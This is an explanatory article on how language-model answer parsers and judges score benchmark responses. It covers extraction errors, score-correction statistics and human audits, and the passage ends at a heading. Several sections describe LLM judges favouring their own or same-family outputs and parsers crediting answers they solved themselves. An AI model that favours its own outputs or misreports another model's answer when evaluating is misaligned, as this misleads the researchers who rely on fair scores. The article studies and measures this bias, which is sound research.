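# Extraction errors and self-preference when one language model parses another's answers

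## What an answer parser does and where a second model enters

Researchers measure what a large language model can do by giving it a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and counting the right answers. The model replies in ordinary prose, so an answer parser has to pick out the answer before a program can check it against the answer key. The parser may be a handful of text-matching rules or, in many current evaluations, a second language model. A second model can misread the response, and it can also treat its own text, or text from a closely related model, more leniently than text from unrelated models. This leniency is called self-preference, and researchers have studied it mainly in judges, which are language models that assess how good or how correct a response is.

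### One question from prompt to ranking

An evaluation starts with a prompt, which holds the question and any instructions about the form of the answer. Suppose the question is this: a box holds 12 pens, Maya buys 4 boxes and gives away 9 pens, so how many does she have left? The reference answer, the one in the answer key, is 39. The tested model generates a response, meaning the full text it produces for that question:

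> Four boxes hold 48 pens. Giving away 9 leaves 41. No, 48 minus 9 is 39, so Maya has 39 pens left, enough for a class of 30.

Extraction comes next. The parser reads the response and returns the final answer stated in it. Answer matching then decides whether that extracted answer is equivalent to the reference answer, which is trivial for whole numbers and harder for fractions or formulas. The question scores one or zero, the average over all questions is the model's accuracy, and sorting models by accuracy gives the ranking. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, write the accuracy as a function of both the tested model *f* and the extraction method *s*:

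$$\mathrm{Acc}(f,s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[s(t_i)=a_i\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is the response to question *i*, $a_i$ is the reference answer, *N* is the number of questions, and the bracket is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they do not. Changing *s* can change the accuracy even when every response stays the same.

A pattern parser consists of fixed text patterns, usually regular expressions (a notation for describing strings of characters). A strict pattern accepts a number only after a set phrase such as "the answer is". The pens response has no such phrase, so the strict pattern returns nothing, even though the response contains an answer. This is called a parse failure. An empty result never equals the reference answer, so a correct response scores zero. A loose pattern accepts any number. It returns 30, the size of the class, if it takes the last number, and 48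 if it takes the first. Both are misextractions, meaning that the parser returns an answer that the response did not give as its final answer. A model parser, which is a language model instructed to report the final answer, should return 39, since it can use the word "No" and the sentence around the number.

Pattern parsers used in practice mix strict and loose rules. For mathematics questions, *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) tries patterns from strict to loose, starting with an explicit "Final answer is 3", then boxed expressions and "answer: 3", and finally a bare "3" anywhere in the text. For multiple-choice questions, it accepts a bare letter only when that is the whole response, because matching one anywhere would be too risky. *AutoMedPrompt* (2025) takes the first standalone capital from A to E in a response to a medical question. On its own, that rule would return A for any response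 that opens "A patient with chest pain", but *AutoMedPrompt* also checked matches by hand.

The extracted answer also depends on which match the parser keeps. Molfese and colleagues try 18 patterns in sequence and keep the first match, while *ABCD* (2026) keeps the last occurrence of each pattern. In the response "the answer is 41; no, the answer is 39", the first match is 41 and the last is 39. When no pattern fits, *ABCD* picks an answer at random, so a response it can't parse still has a one-in-ten chance of scoring a point on a ten-option question.

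All of this assumes that the response has a final answer. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) count a later answer if it corrects an earlier one, and use the label "no valid answer" if the response wavers between answers without settling. Molfese and colleagues told their human annotators to use the same label for contradictory reasoning, refusals, irrelevant replies, responses that hit the length limit, and mismatched labels, such as "A. Paris" when Paris is option C. A parser that returns a letter in any of these cases makes an extraction error, even if the letter happens to be right.

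### Why evaluators turned to models

Evaluators used to avoid extraction on multiple-choice questions by ending the prompt with "Answer:" and comparing the probabilities that the tested model assigned to the letters A to D as its next token. This takes little compute, but it cannot work when the model writes out its reasoning first, which evaluators increasingly want because step-by-step reasoning tends to raise accuracy. Molfese and colleagues measured part of that gain with five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Dropping the instruction to answer in a fixed form raised accuracy by 2.3 points across all subjects of one exam benchmark, and by 5 points on its science and mathematics questions.

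Free text is also harder to read. Molfese and colleagues' annotators marked 29 of 250 responses as having no valid answer when the prompt asked for reasoning, compared with 5 of 250 when it demanded a fixed form without reasoning.

Pattern parsers have more trouble finding answers than people do. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a pattern parser returned nothing for each model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this happened on 0.1% of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 16.1% of the harder MMLU-Pro, and 25.2% of GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Harder questions probably lead to longer working, which leaves more ways to phrase the conclusion. The parser returned nothing on 97.6% of ARC-Challenge for the smallest EuroLLM model, so a pattern-based score would barely measure that model's knowledge of science.

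Yu and colleagues argue that such scores are unfair because a benchmark of knowledge or reasoning should not mark a model down for ignoring a formatting instruction, which is a different skill. This objection is weaker when a user needs the format, for example because another program reads the output. It also matters less for models that comply, and *ABCD* reports that most models matched its first and strictest pattern in over 95% of outputs. But non-compliance is so uneven across models that a single pattern is hard to defend when comparing them.

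A model parser should be able to handle paraphrased answers. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) adopted one for grade-school arithmetic after finding that scores differed widely when one strict pattern and a language model read the same kind of final answer. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) also chose model-based assessment over patterns, and justified the choice with a comparison in which every prompt asked for the words "the answer is X".

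### Four set-ups and what each one sees

The second model can do the extraction, the matching, or both together, or it can replace both steps. Its input limits the mistakes it can make.

| Set-up | What it sees | What it returns | Errors open to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern parser | The response | A matched string, or nothing | Parse failure; misextraction |
| Model parser that only extracts | The response, often the answer options, sometimes the question | An answer, or "no valid answer" | Parse failure; misextraction, including an answer of its own |
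| Model that extracts and matches in one call | The question, the response and the reference answer | Correct or incorrect | The same misreadings, now hidden inside a verdict; credit for a right answer mentioned in passing |
| Judge that rates quality | The question and one or more responses, often with no reference answer | A choice, a score or a verdict on a criterion | Wrong estimates of quality, including self-preference |

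*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses a model parser that only extracts. Its prompts tell a Qwen 3 model to pull out values of one kind, such as a ticket price, and list the possible values when they form a fixed set. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, split the work between two calls. Their parser sees the answer options and the response, and is told not to invent content. A separate grader then sees the question, the options, the reference answer and the extracted answer. Because the extracted answer is saved in a file, anyone can compare it with the response. When a model extracts and matches in one call, it outputs only "correct" or "incorrect", which doesn't show whether a wrong verdict came from a misreading or a bad comparison.

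A model that sees the reference answer can mark a wrong response correct. Suppose the reference answer is 39, and a response works out 39 but then changes its answer to 41. The model can find 39 in the text and give the point. An extractor that doesn't see the reference answer isn't biased towards 39 in this way, unless it solves the problem itself.

A model parser sometimes misextracts an answer by solving the question itself instead of reading the response. If the pens response is cut off after its second sentence, the tested model's answer is 41, which is wrong. A parser that redoes the subtraction returns 39, and the tested model gets credit for arithmetic that the parser did. Yu and colleagues show the parser the question in their extraction prompt, but tell it not to have "subjective thoughts" about the question. Wang and colleagues leave the question out, which makes this error less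 likely but still possible, since a response often restates the problem.

Molfese and colleagues deliberately provoked the behaviour by giving Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned parsers texts that listed all the options of a question and chose none, so that "no valid answer" was the only right output. The parser built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still named a letter for 54% to 59% of the texts that claimed one option was easy to identify. Between 68% and 70% of those letters were correct, on four-option questions where guessing would give 25%, so this parser was evidently solving many of the questions. The smaller parser, built on a Qwen model, named a letter for 97% of the texts that merely listed the options, but only 23% of its letters were correct, which looks like guessing. Real responses seldom look like these texts. Molfese and colleagues ran the test because the parser had assigned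 letters to some responses that were cut off at the length limit, and only 15 of the 1,000 annotated responses were cut off in this way.

When a parser substitutes its own answer for the one in a response, the effect on the ranking depends on which model wrote the response. A strong parser would raise a weak model's score but often leave its own unchanged, because it is likely to repeat the answer it gave when it was tested. Any favouritism towards itself would have to come from something else, such as a generous reading of its own ambiguous responses. A model that judges quality has far more room for favouritism, because there is no single number that it should output.

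### Pairwise choice, numeric score, yes/no verdict

In pairwise choice, the judge sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Judges often favour the response in a particular position, first or second, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) runs every comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time. If the judge picks a different winner in each run, the result is a tie. If only one run produces a winner, that response wins.

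A numeric score rates one response at a time, so the order of responses doesn't matter, but one judge may give a four where another would give the same response a five. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), the judges scored helpfulness on a seven-point scale and most other qualities on a five-point scale.

A yes/no judge decides whether a response meets a stated criterion, such as containing no commas, and the share of criteria met can serve as the score. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that yes/no verdicts avoid both the order and scale problems. The one-call matcher in the table above is also a yes/no judge, and its only criterion is whether the response agrees with the reference answer.

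A judge with self-preference picks its own responses too often in pairwise comparisons, scores them too high on a scale, and marks them as passing criteria that they fail.

### Self-preference, deserved and undeserved

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as the tendency of language models to favour their own responses when they serve as judges. Read literally, that covers a strong model that picks its own response because the response is right. Chen and colleagues therefore use tasks with checkable answers and separate legitimate self-preference from harmful self-preference. With the pens question, where 39 is correct:

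- The judge wrote 39, the other model wrote 41, and the judge picks its own response: deserved.
- The judge wrote 41, the other model wrote 39, and the judge picks its own response: undeserved.

A judge that picks its own wrong answer is not necessarily favouring itself. A model that subtracts badly when it answers may make the same mistake when it judges, and would then choose 41 no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by defining self-preference as the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior response, compared with a similarly inferior response from another model.

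For numeric scores, Spiliopoulou and colleagues similarly count a judge as self-preferring only if it rates its own text above text by others that an independent rater, such as a human expert, considers equally good. Pombal and colleagues allow for general leniency. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 30% of everyone else's is lenient, whereas 30% against 20% gives a ratio of 1.5 and counts as self-preference. Under all the stricter definitions, a model shows self-preference when it overrates its own output beyond any error it makes on other models' output.

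Family preference is the same tendency towards the output of models that share the judge's developer or lineage. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B clearly belong to one family, but Pombal and colleagues concede that the boundary is less clear for other models, because developers train models on each other's output and on similar data. When they measure self-preference, they leave the rest of the judge's family out of the comparison group, because a judge that favoured its whole family would otherwise seem to show no self-preference.

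Self-preference can also be mistaken for family preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that judges ranked answers from their own family more favourably than outside judges did. But the comparison included each judge's own answers, so it cannot establish that the sibling model gained anything. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this problem by never letting a judge score its own output, so any favouritism it finds is family preference alone.

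## How parsing errors change scores and rankings

An evaluation pipeline's hit rate, *h*, is the share of correct answers that it scores as correct, and its false credit rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that it scores as correct. A parse failure on a correct response lowers *h*, and a misextraction that turns a wrong answer into the reference answer raises *f*. A misextraction that swaps one wrong answer for another changes neither rate, so a parser can misread more responses than the scores show.

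### From true accuracy to observed score

Let *a* be the tested model's true accuracy. Correct answers make up a share *a* of its responses, and a share *h* of those score a point. Wrong answers make up the other 1 − *a*, and a share *f* of those also score. The observed score *p* is the sum:

$$p = a\,h + (1-a)\,f$$

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false credit rate of 0.01. It gets 760 points for its correct answers and 2 for its wrong ones, so its observed score is 76.2%, not 80%.

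The formula can be rearranged as *p* = *f* + *a*(*h* − *f*), which is a straight line in *a*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same line for judges and shows that the error changes direction when the accuracy *a* equals *f*/(*f* + 1 − *h*). Its example judge, with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false credit rate of 0.3, overrates models below 75% accuracy and underrates models above it. For the parser in the previous paragraph, the error changes direction at about 17%, so the parser underrates every model whose accuracy is above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test.

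### Equal and unequal error rates

If two models have the same *h* and *f*, the gap between their observed scores is

$$p_1-p_2=(h-f)\,(a_1-a_2)$$

A true gap of 2 points becomes 1.88 points at the rates above. The order stays the same as long as *h* is larger than *f*, although a smaller gap is harder to tell from chance.

Letting the parser guess when it finds no answer raises every score a little, but it compresses the gap between scores as much as scoring those responses zero does. Suppose the parser finds no answer in the same share *u* of right and wrong responses. If those responses score zero, *h* is 1 − *u* and *f* is 0. If the parser instead picks one of *k* options at random, as one of the pattern parsers described earlier does, both rates rise by *u*/*k* and their difference is still 1 − *u*.

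Unequal rates can reverse the order. The table compares an 80% model with a 78% model in two invented cases, with 1,000 questions each.

| Model | Hit rate | False credit rate | Points for correct answers | Points for wrong answers | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% model, both cases | 0.95 | 0.01 | 760 | 2 | 76.2% |
| 78% model, easier to read | 0.99 | 0.01 | 772.2 | 2.2 | 77.4% |
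| 78% model, also the parser | 0.95 | 0.12 | 741 | 26.4 | 76.7% |

In the first case, the weaker model leads by 1.2 points without any favouritism, perhaps only because it states its answers in a form that the parser handles better. In the second case, the parser shows self-preference. It reads its own correct answers no better than the other model's, but it credits 12% of its own wrong answers as correct, which puts it half a point ahead.

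Favouritism in the second case, where the parser credits wrong answers, has to be fairly large to change the ranking. With everything else equal, the 78% model takes the lead once its hit rate passes 97.4%, a rise of less than 2.5 points, whereas its false credit rate has to pass 9.5%. This is because only 22% of its answers are wrong, so there are few wrong answers to credit. On a harder benchmark, where more answers are wrong, a smaller bias can change the ranking. For example, a false credit rate of 3.6% is enough for a 28% model to overtake a 30% model.

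The favoured model's 76.7% is still below its true 78%, so the score doesn't look inflated. It is also impossible to tell from the scores alone whether a model gained from clear formatting or from a lenient parser, because each model has only one score, *p*, which depends on three unknowns.

### Undoing the error

Someone who knows *h* and *f* can solve for the true accuracy:

$$a=\frac{p-f}{h-f}$$

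For the first case this gives (0.762 − 0.01)/0.94 = 0.80 and (0.7744 − 0.01)/0.98 = 0.78, which restores the right order. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Researchers who study judges still call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

The correction works badly when *h* is close to *f*. It divides by the difference *h* − *f*, which statisticians call Youden's *J*, so a small *J* magnifies every error in the inputs. When *h* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.01, a one-point error in *p* becomes an error of 1.06 points in the corrected accuracy. When *h* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.5, it becomes ten points. If the two rates are equal, every model gets the same expected score regardless of its true accuracy, so the correction can't recover that accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists *h* > *f*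 as an assumption of the method.

A score of exactly zero causes a separate problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for failures in conversations with transaction agents. It reported none in one batch, although it caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. With no false alarms, the correction divides zero by the judge's hit rate and returns zero, however many failures the judge missed. Likewise, if a parser scores a model at 0% on a very hard benchmark, the corrected score is still zero, however many correct answers the parser missed.

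The correction also fails when *h* and *f* come from another model's responses. Take the first case again, and suppose that an evaluator measured the parser's error rates only on the 80% model. Applying them to the 78% model gives (0.7744 − 0.01)/0.94, or 81.3%. The weaker model now leads by 1.3 points, slightly more than before the correction. If *h′* and *f′* are the borrowed rates, the error in the corrected accuracy is

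$$\frac{a\,(h-h')+(1-a)\,(f-f')}{h'-f'}$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives this expression in different notation and shows how judge errors distort results on real data. It compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judges saw each response with its final answer letter removed and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct option. This is much harder than reading off an answer, so the judges' error rates are far higher than a decent parser's, but the same arithmetic applies.

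In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but its raw score was 12.7 points lower with Mistral Large as the judge. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma 3's, and it accepted more than 60% of each model's wrong responses. Correcting both scores with rates measured on Qwen moved the estimated difference to −33.0 points. Using each model's own rates removed this confident error, but the 95% interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, comes from the same family as Gemma 3, yet it also accepted only 75% of Gemma 3's correct responses, against 97.5% of Qwen's. This is the opposite of what family preference would produce. Since two unrelated judges both accepted fewer of Gemma 3's correct responses, the cause was more likely something in its biology responses.

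In mathematics, the true gap was 0.3 points, and the difference in *J* between the two models was small enough to be chance. Correcting with borrowed rates still changed the raw gap under Mistral Large from −4.6 points to −8.9, with an interval that excluded zero. So when two models are nearly tied, an evaluator can't safely share error rates between them just because a test finds no significant difference in those rates. In law, Mistral Large's *J* was below 0.2 for both models, but the raw gap was almost exactly right (2.5 points against a true 2.6) because Mistral Large had overrated both by about the same amount.

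Applied work also borrows error rates estimated on different data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses 164 labelled pairs of peer-review comments to estimate how often a model misjudges whether two comments are similar, then uses those rates to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, and the paper calls applying the rates to such pairs "plausible but untested".

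### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Evaluators usually report how often a parser or judge agrees with human readers, not *h* and *f* for each model. For the 80% model above, the comparison on 1,000 responses looks like this:

| | Pipeline scores correct | Pipeline scores wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reads correct | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Human reads wrong | 2 | 198 | 200 |
| Total | 762 | 238 | 1,000 |

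The two agree on 958 responses, or 95.8%. Some of that agreement comes free, because most answers are correct and a careless pipeline could mark nearly everything correct. Cohen's kappa, written κ, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept its own totals but assigned verdicts at random:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.958, and $p_e$ is the chance agreement, 0.8 × 0.762 + 0.2 × 0.238 = 0.657. Kappa is therefore 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A pipeline that marked all 1,000 responses correct would agree with the human on 80% of them but have a kappa of 0.

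Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it reveals little about whether rankings are right. Across the pooled responses of the two models in the first reversal, the pipeline agrees with human readers 97.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.92. For the two models in the self-preference case, the figures are 94.6% and 0.85. The first pipeline scores higher on both measures, yet it gives the wrong model the larger lead. Rankings depend on how errors differ between models, and pooling the responses hides that difference.

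An average over more models can hide a larger error rate for one of them. Suppose an evaluator checks equal numbers of responses from 20 models and finds 99% agreement overall. All the errors could belong to one model, whose agreement would be only 80%. Pattern parsers have produced errors this uneven, as the contrast between Llama 3 and the smallest EuroLLM on school science questions showed.

### How much a 300-answer audit can establish

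Suppose people check 300 extracted answers and find 7 errors. The parser's measured accuracy is then 97.7%, but a different sample of 300 could have given a slightly different figure. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is 95.3% to 98.9%, calculated by Wilson's method, which works well when there are few errors.

That interval is 3.6 points wide, and neighbouring models near the top of a leaderboard are often only a point or two apart. An error rate that all models share shrinks the gaps without reordering the models, so a fairer comparison uses the difference between two models' error rates. If people check 300 answers from each of two models and find 7 errors in each set, the 95% margin on that difference is about ±2.4 points, still more than the gap in the worked cases. Narrowing the interval for a single model to ±0.5 points would take around 3,500 checked answers.

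Many audits spread the sample over all the tested models. A sample of 300 answers from 20 models has only 15 per model, and if none of those 15 contains an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on that model's error rate is still 18%.

The false credit rate is harder still to estimate, because only wrong answers can be falsely credited. A random sample of 300 responses from a model with 80% accuracy includes about 60 wrong ones. Even if the pipeline credits none of them, the false credit rate could still be close to 5%. But an audit of this size could detect the self-preference in the second worked case. A model with 78% accuracy would give about 66 wrong answers, and the pipeline would credit about 8 of them at a 12% false credit rate, compared with fewer than one at a 1% rate.

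### Correcting scores with a small labelled sample

Statisticians have recently included the audit in the score estimate. The evaluator runs the judge on every answer, has people label a small sample, and uses those labels to correct the overall score and estimate how uncertain the correction is.

Lee and colleagues use the Rogan–Gladen correction. Their sample contains $m_1$ responses that humans marked correct, which give an estimate of *h*, and $m_0$ that humans marked wrong, which give an estimate of *f*. With *n* unlabelled responses, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

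$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-a)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+a^2\,\dfrac{h(1-h)}{m_1}}{(h-f)^2}$$

The first term is the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. The other two come from the labelled sample, and extra model-graded data doesn't reduce them. For the 80% model, with *h* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.01, 200 labels split evenly between correct and wrong responses leave a 95% margin of error of about ±3.7 points, even with unlimited questions.

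An even split wastes labels here because most of the model's answers are correct, so most of the uncertainty comes from *h*. Lee and colleagues first label a small pilot sample, around ten responses of each kind, and then divide the remaining labels according to the estimated error rates. In this example, their rule would assign about 175 of the 200 labels to correct responses and reduce the margin to ±2.9 points. Ignoring the parser and scoring the model on 200 human-read responses would give ±5.5 points.

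Model-graded data does not always beat human labels alone. A judge that makes both kinds of error equally often must be right more than about 85% of the time to meet Lee and colleagues' condition. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none met the condition. A good parser should meet it easily, since reading an answer is easier than predicting a preference.

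Correction can also make a ranking worse. Using the Arena data, Lee and colleagues ranked six models by win rate, with 10% of the human votes used for the correction, and repeated this over 100 random splits. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never recovered the full human ranking, while the corrected scores did so in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores recovered it in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in only 46%. GPT-4.1's errors hardly changed the order, so noise in the estimated rates did more harm than the errors themselves. When 40% of the votes were used for the correction, the corrected scores recovered the ranking more often than the raw scores (75% against 61%).

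Prediction-powered inference, a general method that statisticians published in 2023, avoids dividing by *h* − *f*. It takes the observed score and adds the average difference between the human label $y_j$ and the pipeline's verdict $\hat y_j$ over *m* labelled responses:

$$\hat a = p+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(y_j-\hat y_j\right)$$

If the human readers find 78% of a sample correct and the parser credits 76.7% of the same sample, the evaluator adds 1.3 points to the model's overall score. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the parser's or judge's verdicts by a weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the verdicts are biased. If λ is chosen well, it is near zero for a useless judge, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

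Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples if the labelled responses are drawn at random. They tested both methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 10% of each set labelled (fewer than 50 votes). The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. Uncorrected intervals were narrow, but for several pairings they never contained the true win rate.

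When the parser is accurate, the two methods give similar margins of error. With the rates from the worked example and 200 randomly chosen labels, the margin is about ±2.8 points for plain prediction-powered inference and about ±2.9 for Rogan–Gladen. The margins differ much more when *h* − *f* is small.

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that *h* and *f* are the same in the labelled sample as in the rest of the data, but it allows the share of correct answers to differ. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average difference between label and verdict is the same in both, and that difference usually changes when accuracy does. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, where the test accuracy stayed at 50% and the accuracy in the labelled sample ranged from 25% to 75%, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased. Both methods assume that the human labels are correct.

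Rogan–Gladen takes less work if an evaluator can measure *h* and *f* once and reuse them for every new model. Self-preference violates that assumption, because a parser that favours its own responses has, by definition, a different *h* or *f* for them. Prediction-powered inference has the same problem when it corrects one model with labels from another, since Fiedler shows that it then becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula, including the division by *h* − *f*. When each model had its own labels, PPI++ was the steadiest method in his study, although in the biology comparison it estimated a gap of about 14 points when the true gap was 4.8.

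The evaluator also has to fix the sampling plan in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work in this area assumes evaluators don't use earlier results to choose what to label next. A team that collects extra labels for whichever two models look closest breaks that assumption and needs methods built for adaptive sampling.

Labeling responses separately for every model takes a lot of human reading. For two models with error rates like those in the worked example, people would have to read roughly 3,000 responses from each to reduce the margin of error on the difference between them to one point.

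## Checking parsers against human readers

Besides a human check in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, four studies have compared parsers with human readers, each with far fewer than 3,000 readings per model. The studies gave people different tasks, so their agreement figures are not directly comparable.

| Study | Tested models | What people read | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molfese and colleagues | Eight, 1 to 8 billion parameters | 1,000 responses, one benchmark | The letter the response settled on, or "no valid answer" |
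| Yu and colleagues | More than ten | 9,443 responses in two test sets | The final answer, in two rounds of labelling |
| *EuroLLM-22B* | Three, 27 to 70 billion parameters | 1,200 responses, four benchmarks | Whether the answer matched the reference |
| *BERT-as-a-Judge* | 36, 135 million to 70 billion parameters | 3,212 annotations across 15 benchmarks | Correct or incorrect, to check a model's labels |

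People who only compare the response with the reference answer miss extraction errors that don't change the score. They can catch these errors by writing down the extracted answer.

### Agreement falls when responses are free-form

Molfese and colleagues ran their models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of 5,700 exam questions in 57 subjects, under four prompts. One contained only the question and its options, one included an instruction to reason step by step, one required a fixed answer format, and one included five solved examples. They sampled 1,000 responses, balanced across the prompts. Four people each read 400 of these, 200 that all four read and 200 that no one else read. The revised version covers eight tested models, up from five in the first.

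The parsers were a set of patterns and the two xFinder extractors that Yu and colleagues had trained. The table gives Cohen's kappa (chance-corrected agreement) multiplied by 100.

| Compared with human readers | Question only | Reasoning | Fixed form | Solved examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern parser | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 92.5 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
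| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 95.2 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 98.5 |

The choice of parser hardly matters when the prompt fixes the answer form, but it matters more when the model reasons first. If the four letters are about equally common, the kappas for reasoning prompts correspond to roughly 31 disagreements in 250 responses for the patterns, 20 for either extractor and 6 for a second human. With the fixed form, the extractors disagree with people on about 3 in 250. Increasing the extractor's size sixteenfold brought no measurable improvement.

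These errors are large enough to change a conclusion about prompting. Averaged over the eight models, the pattern parser gave 57.6% accuracy with reasoning and 57.7% with the fixed form, so reasoning appeared not to help. xFinder gave 60.3% and 58.0%. The pattern parser had extracted no answer from 8.2% of the reasoning responses, compared with 0.6% of the fixed-form ones. The revised study also found a smaller benefit from simply dropping the format instruction than the five-model version did. The benefit was 1.7 points across all subjects and 2.5 in science and mathematics.

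### Missed answers and reversed rankings

The models in that study were small. *EuroLLM-22B* made a similar comparison with Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, on 100 questions each from MMLU (exam questions), MMLU-Pro, GPQA and GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic). The model reader was a panel of three language models whose yes/no verdicts were averaged into one score. The panel and a human annotator both received the question, the response and the reference answer. Each cell below gives the accuracy according to the patterns, the model panel and the human, in that order.

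| Benchmark | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84 / 88.7 / 89 | 79 / 84 / 85 | 80 / 80 / 80 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56 / 66.3 / 66 | 59 / 73.7 / 73 | 59 / 61 / 59 |
| GSM8K | 57 / 92.3 / 92 | 59 / 90 / 90 | 82 / 93 / 93 |
| GPQA | 42 / 49.3 / 50 | 54 / 64 / 62 | 46 / 46.3 / 46 |

*EuroLLM-22B* highlights MMLU, where Gemma scores one point above Qwen using the patterns but five points below using the human reader. The two methods differ more on other benchmarks in the same data. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma leads Llama by three points using the patterns but trails by seven using the human reader. On GSM8K, Gemma's lead over Qwen falls from 23 points using the patterns to three using the human reader.

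The report also gives the correlation between the patterns' verdicts and the human's, which is only 0.34 for Llama on GSM8K. That sounds as if the patterns were nearly useless, but the number hides a simple kind of error. Both verdicts are yes or no, so the correlation *r* and the two scores *p* and *q* determine how often both readers credited the same response:

$$P(\text{both})=pq+r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

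With *p* = 0.57, *q* = 0.92 and *r* = 0.34, this comes to 0.57, which is the patterns' whole score. The human therefore also credited every answer that the patterns credited. The same holds, to rounding, for all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, so the patterns' false credit rate was zero throughout and their hit rate is their score divided by the human's. On GSM8K the hit rate is 62% for Llama, 66% for Qwen and 88% for Gemma. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks it is 100% for Gemma and between 81% and 94% for the other two.

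So the patterns reordered the models only because they missed correct answers at different rates, which is the first of the two ways to reverse a ranking in the worked examples. *EuroLLM-22B* attributes most of this to formatting. Models put their answers in bold, italics or boxes, while Gemma kept more closely to the requested form, "the answer is X". The patterns came from another model's technical report, and nobody had tuned them to these three models. A pattern that ignored bold markers would probably have recovered many of the lost answers. The 97.9 that Molfese and colleagues measured for fixed-form responses is a fairer guide to how well careful patterns can work, at least on multiple-choice questions.

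### Finding the answer and still marking it wrong

A pattern can extract the right text from a response, but the answer can still be marked wrong when that text is compared with the reference answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* measures extraction errors and matching errors separately for 36 models on multiple-choice questions, questions about a given passage, and mathematics with free-form answers. Every prompt included an instruction to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer.

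Parse failures were most common in mathematics. The pattern found no answer in over 60% of responses from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and in around 20% of those from Qwen 3 32B. On the other two kinds of question, most mid-sized and large models had failure rates close to zero. Failure rates alone overstate the effect on scores, because a parse failure lowers a score only when the answer was correct. The pattern failed on a quarter of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's GPQA responses, but the model lost only 0.9 points to parse failures across the multiple-choice benchmarks, so most of its unparsed responses must have been wrong.

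It lost another 22.3 points in matching. Qwen 3 32B lost 0.5 points to parse failures and 23.3 to matching, and fell about 18 places in the multiple-choice ranking of the 36 models. Gemma 3 4B lost no points and rose about six places. On questions about a passage, the pattern located almost every Gemma answer, but Gemma's measured accuracy fell by 12 to 31 points, depending on the model's size. This was often because the answers were wordier than the reference.

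This is why using a model only when the pattern returns nothing helps little. *BERT-as-a-Judge* tested this approach with its own trained classifier as the fallback. On multiple-choice questions, the share of correct verdicts rose from 88.8% to 90.5%, compared with 97.7% when the classifier read every response. The fallback did not check responses where the pattern had extracted an answer and then mismatched it.

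### Training a small extractor

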